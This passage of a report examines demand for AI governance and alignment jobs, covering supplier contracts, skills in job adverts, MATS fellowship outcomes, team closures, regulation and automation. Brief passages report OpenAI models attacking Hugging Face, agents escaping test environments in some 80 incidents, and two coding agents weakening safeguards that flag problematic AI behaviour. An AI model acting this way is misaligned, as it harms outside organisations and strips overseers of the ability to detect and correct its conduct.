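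Some AI rules are also less strict for small firms, as in the 2026 US guidance on bank models. If AI rules in general develop this way, the burden relative to size would be heaviest for firms with several hundred employees, which are too big to be exempt but can't support a full team. The small firm in the invented example is that size, whereas a firm of 20 people might not need the three fixed posts.

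### How large buyers pass requirements to suppliers

A small supplier that is exempt from a rule may still have to meet it because a customer insists. Large companies have made such demands about data protection for years. The GDPR requires firms that process personal data for a customer to accept certain contract terms and pass them on to their subcontractors.

With AI, it might work like this. An insurer with 50,000 employees wants to buy software that sorts claims from a company with 40.

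1. The insurer sends a questionnaire. It asks which model the software uses, what data it was trained on and how the company tested it.
2. The contract requires the supplier to share test results, give notice before changing the model, report incidents within a few days and allow an audit.
3. The supplier needs some of the same information from the developer of the model. It has little bargaining power there, so it has to rely mostly on what the developer publishes.
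4. At each renewal, the insurer asks for updated answers.

When an insurer questions its vendors about AI, both sides have work to do. The insurer needs people who can write the questions and judge the answers. In the IAPP survey, 24% of respondents expected their vendor management department to become more involved in AI governance. The share was 42% where 11 to 20 people already worked on AI governance, which suggests that larger teams pay more attention to suppliers.

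A company that buys an AI model still has to do some of the testing itself. Cohere, which develops AI models for businesses, lets customers run them on their own servers, where Cohere can't access their data. It expects customers to do their own testing after they adapt a model or build it into another system, because these changes can introduce bias. A contract can require Cohere to provide information about its model, but only the customer can test the finished system.

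For the supplier, the cost depends on the number of customers who ask. If 40 customers each send a different questionnaire that takes two days to answer, the total is 80 working days a year, or more than a third of a full-time job. A recognised certificate that cut each answer to half a day would save 60 of those days. The supplier then has a good reason to pay for one, which brings in three kinds of business:

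- **Consultancies** write the policies and prepare the evidence. Kroll, a risk advisory firm, told Sentinella and colleagues that it was expanding its AI risk practice, which draws on lawyers, data scientists, forensic experts and red teams.
- **Auditors** examine the supplier once and issue a report or certificate that many customers may accept.
- **Software vendors** sell tools that keep a list of AI systems, store test results and reuse old answers. Credo AI, which published the survey report with the IAPP, is one of them, so it benefits when companies see AI governance as a priority.

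If 15 small suppliers share one consultant, only the consultancy advertises a job. If the consultancy is large, as many are, a count of postings by employer size would attribute that job to a large firm even though small firms pay for it.

No figures seem to exist on how many supply contracts include requirements for AI, or how many jobs result from them. Researchers could compare small software companies that sell to banks and insurers with similar companies that sell to consumers. If the first group spent much more on AI governance, including consultants and audits, contracts would be the likely reason.

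## Which skills do employers ask for, and can they find them?

For AI governance roles, employers mostly want people who can communicate, manage projects and apply the law, while alignment researchers need to design and run experiments. Many organisations say they need more governance staff, but there is little evidence that they are hard to find. In alignment research, junior applicants are plentiful but senior researchers seem scarce.

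### Skills that set these jobs apart

Most adverts for office jobs ask for communication skills, so a list of the most requested skills says little about what makes a job different. Wiese and colleagues therefore used the location quotient, which economists normally use to compare a region's industries with those of a whole country. Here it is the share of postings in one group that ask for a skill, divided by the share of all postings that ask for it:

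Location quotient = (k ÷ n) ÷ (P ÷ N)

- k is the number of postings in the group that ask for the skill
- n is the number of postings in the group
- P is the number of all postings that ask for the skill
- N is the number of all postings

A skill scores 4 if 4% of AI ethics postings ask for it and 1% of all postings do. The team treated any score above 1 as a sign of a core competency. For the comparison, they used about 39 million US postings from 2023 and grouped skills into Lightcast's broader categories. "Regulation and Legal Compliance", for example, includes data ethics and knowledge of privacy laws.

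A skill with a high score is distinctive but may still be rare. For example, a skill in 0.4% of ethics postings and 0.1% of all postings scores 4. Common skills can't score highly. If half of all postings asked for communication, its score would be only 2 even if every governance posting asked for it.

Ethics and governance postings both included a mix of technical, managerial and legal skills. Ethics postings emphasised technology and research, along with strategy, policy and regulation. Governance postings put less emphasis on science and technical work and more on project management, leadership, business analysis, and legal and regulatory knowledge.

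The occupations fit this pattern. Four of the five with the highest share of AI ethics postings were in computing: research scientists, systems managers, data scientists and database architects. The fifth was financial specialists, who led the governance list. Systems managers and data scientists were also on both lists, so employers hiring them may want either kind of skill.

Some of these results follow from the method. The team picked out governance postings by searching for words such as "compliance", so compliance skills were bound to score highly among them. They also compared AI jobs with all other jobs, including cashiering and nursing, so programming would score highly for almost any AI job. The contrast between ethics and governance postings is more reliable, because both groups were compared with the same baseline. The true difference may be larger, since about 30% of the postings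 in each group are also in the other.

Adverts also leave out qualities that matter in the job. Few employers ask for bravery, for example. Rismani and Moon cite Gambelin, a writer on AI ethics, who considers it the most important characteristic of an AI ethicist because the job often means taking responsibility for possible harm where no regulation exists.

### What privacy employers ask for

Privacy staff do much of the work of AI governance, so their job adverts show in more detail what employers expect. Yener and colleagues collected 2,254 US postings from LinkedIn and Indeed between June and August 2025. They kept the 1,143 that had a privacy-related search term in the title and a privacy duty in the description, then used software to search the text for skills, qualifications and laws.

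| What the advert mentions | Number | Share of 1,143 |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | 1,030 | 90% |
| Collaboration | 856 | 75% |
| Leadership | 784 | 69% |
| Cloud platforms and technologies | 599 | 52% |
| GDPR | 594 | 52% |
| HIPAA, the US health privacy law | 525 | 46% |
| NIST frameworks | 322 | 28% |
| Privacy impact assessments | 107 | 9% |
| Python | 96 | 8% |

Employers asked for each of the three interpersonal skills more often than any technical one. Only about one advert in twelve mentioned Python, the programming language that most AI researchers use. Adverts often mentioned cloud platforms, which suggests that privacy staff need to understand where a company keeps its data, but they can do that without writing software.

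The adverts mostly targeted mid-career candidates. About 35% asked for four to six years' experience and 29% for one to three years, while 18% gave no figure. Of the adverts, 73% required a degree, usually a bachelor's. Computer science and related engineering subjects came up 227 times and law only 74 times, even though "Privacy Counsel" was the most common title. The figure for law may be too low, because an advert for a lawyer can ask for admission to the bar without naming a degree.

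Yener and colleagues read 100 of the adverts to find terms missing from their lists, but didn't measure how often the software made mistakes. The word "leadership", for example, could match a sentence about the company's leadership team. The counts for named laws and programming languages are probably more accurate than those for interpersonal skills.

### A new occupation or an extra duty?

Of the privacy adverts, 51% mentioned artificial intelligence, but only 68 (6%) had "AI" in the job title. Several of these titles seemed to add AI to an existing job, such as "Global Privacy Counsel, AI Governance" and "VP, Product Privacy and AI Legal".

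The team also used software to sort the adverts into 18 themes by their wording. AI came up in several themes, including legal work, risk monitoring and data governance. The two themes most clearly about AI (monitoring AI models for risk and legal oversight of AI products) together covered under 6% of the adverts. This suggests that privacy employers had mostly added AI to various existing jobs.

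But Yener and colleagues warn that their sample can't show whether AI governance is becoming a separate occupation. They searched for privacy jobs, so they would have missed any advert for a "Head of AI Governance" with no privacy term in the title. One of their search phrases was "data privacy and ai governance", which may have brought in extra jobs that combine the two. They also had no comparison group. If half of all adverts for accountants mention AI too, the 51% is weak evidence that privacy jobs are unusual.

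The variety of job titles isn't conclusive either. Privacy has had its own professional association and exams for years, yet the privacy jobs still had 22 families of titles, the largest with only 59 adverts.

A better test would include all adverts with AI governance duties, whatever the job title, and repeat the search over several years. If AI governance is becoming an occupation, employers' requirements should grow more alike and people should start moving between AI governance jobs. For now, it seems to be an extra duty at most organisations and a separate job at a minority. This is consistent with Ladders' listings, where "AI ethicist" titles are rare, and Stanford's survey, where dedicated AI governance roles are rare.

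### What alignment and safety engineering jobs require

No comparable count of adverts seems to exist for alignment research, but one training programme has published the weights it gives to different skills. MATS, formerly SERI MATS, is a 12-week fellowship that pairs trainees with experienced researchers, including some from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* gives the formula that it used in 2026 for applicants who wanted to run experiments on AI models. Multiplied out, the weights are:

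| Skill | Weight |
|---|---|
| Research skills | 50% |
| Machine learning engineering | 17.5% |
| Soft skills | 15% |
| Software engineering | 10.5% |
| Mathematics | 7% |

To account for relevance, MATS multiplied an applicant's research score by 0.85 if their experience was in a neighbouring field and by 0.6 if it was in a distant one. Someone who earned 9 out of 10 for research in a distant field would therefore get 5.4, less than the 6 a mediocre researcher would get for work on the right topic.

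The preferred mix of skills depends on the research. In an analysis of its applications, MATS (2026) found that mentors who study the inner workings of models valued mathematics and research skills most. Mentors who work on control, which aims to limit the harm a misaligned model could do, cared more about software engineering and soft skills.

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. The interviewees found "research taste" the hardest skill to develop in people. It means choosing promising questions, keeping a project to a sensible size and knowing when to drop it. Most technical employers preferred people who could quickly design and run experiments within an existing line of research to people with a new theory of alignment, though most expected this preference to change within two years.

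Frontier developers treat research and implementation as separate jobs. A researcher might find a way to make a model refuse more requests for help with weapons. A safety engineer then has to build this into the product without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. MATS heard that this takes senior software skills and that developers usually choose people from their own engineering teams, who already know the systems. Outsiders therefore have less chance of getting these jobs, many of which may never be advertised.

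Rismani and Moon's earlier study of responsible AI jobs also found that engineers needed skills in software development, machine learning and the design of safe systems. Few people on a bank's AI governance team are likely to have these skills.

### Is there a shortage of governance staff?

An employer can want more staff even when there are enough suitable people, because it may lack the budget to hire them or offer less than they can earn elsewhere. Better evidence of a shortage would be vacancies that stay open unusually long, pay that rises faster than in similar jobs, or employers who start to accept candidates with less experience.

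The most widely used evidence is the IAPP's spring 2024 survey. Sentinella and colleagues write that only 10 of 671 respondents would need no additional AI governance staff in the next year, but elsewhere they describe the same answers as the number of people whom organisations expected to "task" with AI governance. A company could therefore have answered "1–10" if it planned to keep five people already doing the work, or to give the work to its privacy team. Few organisations were recruiting, and the result shows only that nearly all of them expected to have AI governance work, not that nearly all were short of staff.

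Asked about obstacles, 31% of survey respondents chose a shortage of qualified AI professionals, according to the report's chart. The report's summary gives 23.5%. Even the higher figure is well below the 49% who said their organisation didn't understand AI and the 49% who said it didn't understand its compliance duties. "AI professionals" could also include engineers, so some of the 31% may have had trouble hiring people to build AI.

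Small budgets seem to contribute to the shortage of qualified people. Among respondents who reported a shortage, 77% said their AI governance budget was too small, compared with 64% of all respondents. Some of these organisations could perhaps have found people if they had paid more.

In the foreword, Joe Jones of the IAPP and Evi Fuelle of Credo AI describe an "urgent gap" between demand for experts and the number who are ready. The IAPP sells training and exams in AI governance, so it benefits if employers believe this, as does Credo AI. They could still be right, but the survey doesn't establish that the gap exists.

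The stronger kinds of evidence are mostly missing:

- **Long vacancies.** There seem to be no published figures on how long AI governance jobs stay open.
- **Rising relative pay.** The best-known pay figures cover a single year, so they can't show whether governance staff are gaining on people in similar jobs.
- **Lower requirements.** Yener and colleagues' adverts come from one summer. The 18% that gave no minimum experience could reflect difficulty in hiring, or employers who leave the question for the interview.

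Repeating their study would help with the last of these. If the share of adverts that ask for at least four years' experience fell sharply while the number of adverts rose, employers would probably be struggling to find people. Adverts would still give only part of the answer because, as Yener and colleagues point out, an employer may advertise for an ideal candidate and relax its demands during the search.

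A shortage of people who combine several skills is more plausible than a general shortage. According to Sentinella and colleagues, employers want someone who understands AI, has experience in risk and compliance, and can turn legislation into company policy. A small company that needs one person with all of these skills may well have trouble hiring, even if there are plenty of good lawyers and engineers.

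### Many juniors, few seniors

About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and it made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants. The selection had three stages:

1. A language model screened out applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard.
2. Language models scored the rest, and about 600 went through.
3. Those 600 chose mentors to apply to, and each mentor's group ranked its applicants.

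About 63 more people went on a waiting list, so mentors had ranked about 50% more people than MATS had places for. This suggests that MATS could have filled a somewhat larger programme with acceptable people.

Other programmes are at least as hard to enter. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) repeats estimates from a post on the forum LessWrong that selective full-time programmes accept 3% to 10% of applicants and part-time remote ones about 20%. It gives an acceptance rate of about 1.6% for Anthropic's fellowship, from more than 2,000 applications. These figures are second-hand. Applicant numbers can't be added across programmes to estimate how many people are trying to enter the field, because one person may apply to several.

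Competition for training places doesn't rule out a shortage of trained researchers. Medical schools reject most applicants in countries that are short of doctors. MATS's interviews suggest a similar problem in alignment research, which works as follows:

1. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well.
2. Organisations have too few senior researchers, so even those with money can't take on many juniors.
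3. They therefore hire people who need little supervision, most of whom are already senior.
4. Juniors struggle to get the experience that would make them senior, and the shortage continues.

MATS's numbers are consistent with the first step. A typical cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. To double its intake at that ratio, MATS would need another 100 mentors from a profession of perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 people, many of whom are juniors themselves, while others already supervise someone.

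New programmes also suggest that experienced people are in demand. MATS now offers residencies of 6 to 24 months for up to 30 researchers a year who can pursue their own line of work, and pays them $155,000 to $285,000 a year. Anthropic has a paid residency for established technical leaders, and another new fellowship is for senior security professionals. Organisations with enough senior applicants would have less reason to create such programmes.

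These findings call for caution because MATS spoke to only 23 people and calls the result a synthesis of impressions. MATS also trains junior researchers and raises money for that work, which gives it an interest in the idea that the field needs better ways to develop them. Some interviewees at larger organisations said they had the capacity to take on more people, but internal headcount limits stopped them. At those organisations, a budget decision would create jobs even without more senior researchers.

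Frontier developers pay all their top technical staff well, so their high salaries don't prove a shortage of senior alignment researchers. It would be much more useful to have several years of pay data that separates senior alignment researchers from junior ones and from the people who build models.

### Where the trainees go

MATS states on its website that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Its older surveys show that "working in" the field doesn't always mean having an employer. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes and got 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or control, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and only 1.4% said they were working on making AI more capable. More than a third of those still in the field were therefore working for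 themselves, which is often insecure and dependent on grants. People whose careers had gone well may have been more likely to reply.

The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports less favourable results for fellows who had stayed on for extra months of research, and so had more training than most. Five months later, 61% were working full-time on AI safety. A third were independent researchers, 22% were studying for a PhD, only 6% worked at technical safety organisations and 17% had not found a job. The percentages fit a group of about 18 people, so the 6% was probably one person. Most had hoped to join a frontier developer, but MATS found no clear case of anyone with that plan succeeding. Hiring has grown since December 2024, and cleverhack reports that MATS now frequently leads to jobs at AI developers.

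These figures don't measure how much difference the fellowship made, because people who can beat 17 other applicants might have found work in the field anyway. MATS could get a better estimate by comparing people on its waiting list with the lowest-ranked people who received an offer. The two groups must have been similar when they applied, so a large gap in their careers three years later would probably be due to the fellowship.

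### What a certificate, a degree or published work is worth

Employers look for privacy certificates. In Yener and colleagues' 1,143 adverts, the Certified Information Privacy Professional (CIPP), an IAPP qualification, appeared 373 times, and a related certificate for privacy managers appeared 251 times. The CISSP, a general security certificate, appeared 145 times. The IAPP's newer Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) appeared only 16 times. Even if all 16 were in adverts that mentioned AI, fewer than 3% of such adverts named it.

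The AIGP dates only from 2024, so employers may not have had time to start asking for it by summer 2025. It may also appear more often in adverts for dedicated AI governance jobs, which the sample mostly left out. But the strongest claim for its value comes from a report by the IAPP, which sells the certificate. In the report, Heather Domin, who leads responsible AI at the technology company HCLTech and holds the certificate herself, says it "stands out when recruiting new staff". She may prefer candidates who have it, but one recruiter's opinion is weak evidence about the whole market.

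The IAPP has also found that people with its certificates tend to earn more. This may be because of the certificate, or because experienced people at employers that pay well are more likely to take the exam. To separate the two, researchers would have to compare people with similar jobs and experience, or follow the same people before and after they qualified. There seems to be no such study for the AIGP. The evidence for the GSDC's certificate is weaker still, since it consists only of the seller's unsupported claim.

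Most privacy jobs formally require a degree. A degree matters less in alignment research, at least in the stated requirements. cleverhack writes that most of the programmes it lists say applicants need neither a PhD nor previous publications in machine learning. The acceptance rates show that these programmes are still selective.

MATS tested whether education and other details in an application predict how well fellows do, measured by mentors' ratings of their skill, research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the field. No single feature, including level of education, was a strong predictor in all three cohorts it studied. Together, the features explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. These percentages are probably too high, because each cohort had only 55 to 67 fellows.

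On a standard coding test, a randomly chosen admitted applicant outscored a randomly chosen rejected one 70% to 78% of the time. But among those admitted, scores had almost no relation to mentors' ratings. MATS recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it.

That may go too far, because MATS can compare ratings only for people it admitted, most of whom had good scores. Height might not predict who scores the most points on a professional basketball team, but it still helps people get onto the team. Similarly, the test and a degree could help identify weak applicants even if they can't rank the strong ones.

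The evidence for published work is somewhat better. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that in the two most recent cohorts it studied, an applicant's publication record was the best predictor of whether they would publish after the program. The cohorts had only 21 and 87 fellows, and the larger one had had about six months to publish. The result is also unsurprising, since people who have published before tend to do so again. MATS didn't test whether publications lead to a job or higher pay.

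Employers seem to value recommendations from people in the field more than any of these. The people MATS interviewed said they learned more about a candidate from having worked with them, or from a trusted colleague who had, than from credentials, interviews or even publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because professors praise all their students so highly. In MATS's application data, too, references from AI safety organisations were more closely linked to selection than other kinds.

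In a 2025 survey by MATS, 32 alumni credited the programme with better skills, 30 with a stronger résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Respondents were probably among the more successful alumni. If they are right, though, much of a fellowship's value comes from meeting someone employers already trust, and an experienced engineer from another industry can't easily do that through a course or an exam.

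## Would the demand survive weaker rules, budget cuts and automation?

Much of the demand for safety and governance work would probably survive weaker AI laws, because customers, lawsuits and older laws also create it. Budget cuts are a more immediate threat to the jobs. Several technology companies have closed well-known teams. Privacy departments, which do much of the AI governance work, also seem to have shrunk. Automation hasn't visibly reduced demand yet, but the tools are improving quickly and there is little data from outside frontier developers.

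### Team closures since 2023

| Date | Team | Company's explanation | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Microsoft, Ethics and Society | Part of wider layoffs; investment in responsible AI would continue | Office of Responsible AI and product teams |
| November 2023 | Meta, Responsible AI | Staff would be closer to the products | Mostly the generative AI division |
| May 2024 | OpenAI, Superalignment | Closer integration with other research | Other research teams |
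| October 2025 | Meta, part of the risk organisation | Automated checks had replaced manual ones | Software, with people for harder cases |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, Mission Alignment | Routine reorganisation | Other teams |
| July 2026 | OpenAI, Preparedness (disputed) | The team still exists | Senior staff in existing teams |

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped product designers anticipate harm. The newsletter Platformer reported that the team had about 30 members in 2020 and seven when Microsoft closed it. But by the end of 2023, Microsoft counted 400 people working on responsible AI, more than half of them full-time. The team's closure is therefore weak evidence of how many people the company employed for such work.

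OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in 2023 to find ways to control AI much more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it within days. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He soon joined Anthropic, a rival developer, to do similar work.

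It is less clear what happened to the preparedness team, which OpenAI reportedly closed weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI denies closing the team and says the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. Constantin writes that nobody appears to have lost a job, but that no single team now has the whole picture. According to Stan, OpenAI's merger of safety and research earlier in July put the safety teams under a research lead for the second time in under two years.

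DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that Google kept a team of about 90 people who work on AI responsibility but moved it from Google DeepMind to the part of the company that handles lobbying and public policy. Some staff worried that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models.

The amount of safety work can grow during reorganisations like these. At OpenAI, contributions to safety and alignment research, measured in workweeks, rose 77% between January and September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). That was the largest absolute increase of any research area the company tracked. OpenAI attributed it to new hires, transfers from other work and the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident. The measure is a proxy for where researchers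 directed their effort, so it doesn't mean OpenAI had 77% more safety staff.

In the three lines model, closing a separate team often moves its members from the second line to the first. A safety engineer on a product team sees a design early, when it is easier to change, but may also report to a manager whose launch the engineer ought to delay. A company can therefore keep every job and still have less independent oversight.

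### Do responsible AI staff have real influence?

A team that can't stop or change a product is easier to cut, because the product can launch on time without it. Two interview studies suggest that many responsible AI staff at technology companies have been in this position.

Rakova, Yang, Cramer and Chowdhury interviewed 26 practitioners for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021). The practitioners described unclear accountability, badly aligned incentives and companies that acted only under outside pressure. Work that depends on outside pressure is likely to lose its budget when the pressure fades.

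Ali, Christin, Smart and Katila (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people who promoted ethics inside technology companies and found three main obstacles:

- Product launches took priority over ethics.
- Companies rewarded what they could measure, and ethical improvements are hard to measure.
- Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that staff relied on to get anything done.

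Those who raised concerns often took a personal risk, because no formal process supported them. The third obstacle also suggests that moving a team can weaken it even if everyone keeps their job. Someone who spent two years winning the trust of one group of engineers may have to start again with another.

A model validator at a large bank is usually in a stronger position, because the bank may be unable to use a model until the validator has reviewed it. Cutting the validation team would then delay lending, so lending managers have a reason to defend the team's budget. This is inferred from how banks organise the work, and nobody seems to have measured whether teams that can block a launch survive cuts more often than teams that only advise.

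### Will AI governance shrink as privacy has?

ISACA (2026), a professional association for people in IT audit, security and privacy, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals worldwide. The median privacy team had five people, down from eight a year earlier. Over the same period, privacy staff took on more AI governance.

The drop may be smaller than it looks, because ISACA doesn't say whether the same organisations answered in both years. Suppose five firms with privacy teams of 3, 5, 8, 12 and 30 people answer the first survey, so the median is 8. If two firms with teams of 2 and 4 join them in the next survey, the median falls to 5, although no team has lost anyone.

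Other answers suggest that some of the drop is real. In the same survey, 43% said their privacy budget was too small, half expected a cut in the next 12 months and only 22% expected an increase. Nearly half said they had too few technical privacy staff. Some of the work has probably moved to contractors or consultants, whom 36% were using more to fill skill gaps.

AI governance could follow the same course. A new law creates a burst of work because a company has to identify its AI systems, write policies and train its staff. Afterwards, it may need fewer people to run the programme. The managers who cut privacy teams when the GDPR work was finished may also cut AI governance teams after the AI Act's high-risk duties apply in December 2027.

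The comparison has limits. Companies are still adding AI systems, and a supplier can change a model's behaviour with an update, so last year's assessment may no longer hold. Some of the missing privacy staff may now be doing AI governance on other teams. If a company with eight privacy staff moves three of them to a new AI governance team, ISACA's median falls even though the company has made no cuts. To detect such moves, a survey would have to follow the same companies over several years and count both teams together.

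AI governance is probably most vulnerable where a small privacy team handles it as an extra duty. If a company cuts such a team from eight people to five, each remaining person has less time for AI governance, but the company is unlikely to announce that it has reduced that work.

### Did hiring slow when the rules weakened?

There is no clear sign that weaker rules reduced demand in the US. President Trump revoked the previous administration's main executive order on AI safety in January 2025. The federal government then opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes. Yet the share of US job postings that listed AI ethics or governance skills rose in 2025. It rose faster than the share that listed machine learning, so the general boom in AI hiring doesn't explain all of the increase.

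Hiring might still have grown more under stricter rules. Most of the rules that US companies follow also stayed in place, including anti-discrimination laws and state privacy laws, so 2025 was only a mild test of whether demand would survive weaker rules.

There is even less evidence for Europe. July 2026, when the EU postponed its high-risk duties, was Ladders' busiest month on record for well-paid jobs that require AI ethics, but Ladders mainly serves the American market. Axipro counted European vacancies only once, in mid-2026.

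The delay might also postpone hiring without reducing it. A provider that needs a year to prepare would have started hiring in August 2025 for the original deadline of August 2026, but it can wait until December 2026 for the new deadline of December 2027. A slow year followed by a recovery in 2027 would fit this explanation. If hiring stayed low through 2027, companies would more likely have decided that the duties need few new staff, or that the EU will postpone them again.

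Regulation has loosened most clearly for smaller American banks, most of which now fall outside the main scope of the federal guidance on models. There seem to be no figures on whether these banks have cut model validators since April.

Federal policy has become stricter for frontier developers. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" among Trump administration officials after Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. That is an unusually direct demand for assurance staff, though it covers very few companies.

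### Customers, insurers and courts

Customer contracts stay in force when a law is weakened. A software supplier that has promised a hospital it will report incidents and allow audits must do so until the contract ends. But some of customers' demand for AI safety work depends indirectly on law. A bank may question its suppliers about AI because examiners question the bank. If the examiners stopped asking, the bank might drop the questions at the next renewal. Customers who ask because they fear losses or bad publicity are more likely to continue.

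Insurers can create demand by excluding AI losses from their policies or by covering them. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A company whose policy contains one has to pay for the excluded losses itself, which gives it more reason to test its systems. In 2025, Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London that can pay out when an AI system performs much worse than it did at the start. An insurer can't offer this unless someone has first measured the system's performance, so each policy needs some AI assurance. The number of jobs either approach has created is unknown.

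Courts and tribunals can hold companies responsible for their automated systems under laws much older than generative AI. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 because its chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2025, a federal judge in California let applicants aged 40 and over seek to bring a nationwide case under a 1967 age discrimination law against Workday, whose software screens job applications.

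Claims like the one against Air Canada are too small to justify much spending on governance. A post that costs C$150,000 a year would have to prevent about 185 of them annually to cover its cost. But if an incident would cost $10 million, a post that costs $150,000 a year is worthwhile when it lowers the yearly chance of an incident by at least 1.5 percentage points, for example from 4% to 2.5%. A finance director can see the salary but can't easily see the lower risk, so when money is short, the post may look like a waste because nothing has gone wrong.

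A serious incident makes the risk much easier to see. OpenAI linked part of its increase in safety work to the Hugging Face attack, and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) sets out the company's plans for security, monitoring and alignment. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from test environments. The state wants a court order requiring safeguards. If it succeeds, OpenAI will need people to build and check those safeguards even if Congress passes no legislation.

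### What the bills in Congress would add

Hashim and colleagues compare three frontier AI bills that were before Congress or in draft at the start of December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who would check the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
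| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, liability for harm to third parties and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would create work for private firms that can test models. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, supported an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act for this reason, and called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" in a statement on Capitol Releases. The SAFE AI Act would put more testing jobs in government. Under all three, developers would also need staff to prepare evidence and answer the evaluators' questions.

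The number of jobs would be small compared with AI governance as a whole. If the SAFE AI Act placed 20 evaluators at each of 15 developers, it would need 300 people, less than 2% of the roughly 19,000 US vacancies in 2025 that listed AI ethics or governance skills. But there are perhaps only 1,000 to 2,000 alignment researchers in the world, and the evaluators would need many of the same skills. The government might have trouble hiring evaluators without taking them from the teams it wanted to inspect. Banks and hospitals would probably hire few extra people, because the bills target developers.

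These bills are an uncertain basis for planning a career. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump as still opposed to regulation at that time. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and the other two bills have none. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Developers might start hiring before then, as companies did before the AI Act applied, but they have little reason to start while the bill is still a draft.

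### Can AI do the work itself?

Whether the demand would survive automation depends on the task. Compliance paperwork looks the easiest to automate because much of it is existing information put into a set form. A language model can draft an impact assessment, compare a contract with a policy or reuse old answers in a supplier questionnaire. Someone still has to check that the answers are true, which can take longer than writing them.

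Companies have been slower to adopt such tools than they expected. Only 13% of respondents in ISACA's survey used AI in their privacy work, while 38% planned to within a year. Both shares were only slightly higher than the year before, so presumably more than a third had planned to start in the previous 12 months and most of them hadn't. The two samples may differ, but companies' plans to automate privacy work are a poor guide to whether they will do it within a year.

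Meta's cuts to its risk organisation in October 2025 show that automation can eliminate jobs when companies do adopt it. The organisation reviewed products partly to meet the terms of a privacy settlement with the US government. Meta told staff that it was replacing manual reviews with automated ones, and had said that people would still handle new and complex cases. The legal duty stayed in force, so the reviews continued, but some of the people who did them lost their jobs.

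Testing and monitoring are harder to classify. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish a task without human help. According to EconoTimes, the estimate was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% for writing code that runs models and serves them to users. Monitoring for misuse or misalignment may resemble monitoring training runs, since both involve watching a stream of data for something unusual. But a monitor that misses one problem in five could be very useful as a first filter and still be unsafe to use alone.

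The agent's trustworthiness also matters. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A reviewer can usually find a compliance analyst's mistake in a form, but an agent that weakens the system for finding mistakes is a more serious problem. A company that automates its safety engineering needs people who can detect when an agent does this.

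Automation of AI research has progressed quickly. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better choices could explain some of the rise. The figures cover AI research in general and don't separate out alignment research.

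The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) also reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction, with a person supervising. The figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Whole projects seem to be harder for AI. Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) answers no, based on early evidence from a test by Epoch AI.

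In a survey of 101 OpenAI researchers, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The question was hypothetical, and OpenAI was putting more effort into safety research in the same months that its agents improved. At this one company, at least, demand for safety work has so far grown as agents have improved.

Junior researchers may be more exposed to automation than senior ones. A well-defined task that takes a few hours is the kind a senior researcher might give a trainee. The researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' research judgement, which resembles the "research taste" that MATS found hardest to develop in people. If agents take over small tasks, trainees will have fewer chances to develop that judgement, and the shortage of senior researchers could get worse. But one of OpenAI's researchers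 had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

### More AI means more to check

Automation also creates work for the people who check its results. In October, OpenAI published a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. A day later it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The Rundown AI suggests that AI developers could face a similar burden when agents propose more improvements to models than people can easily review.

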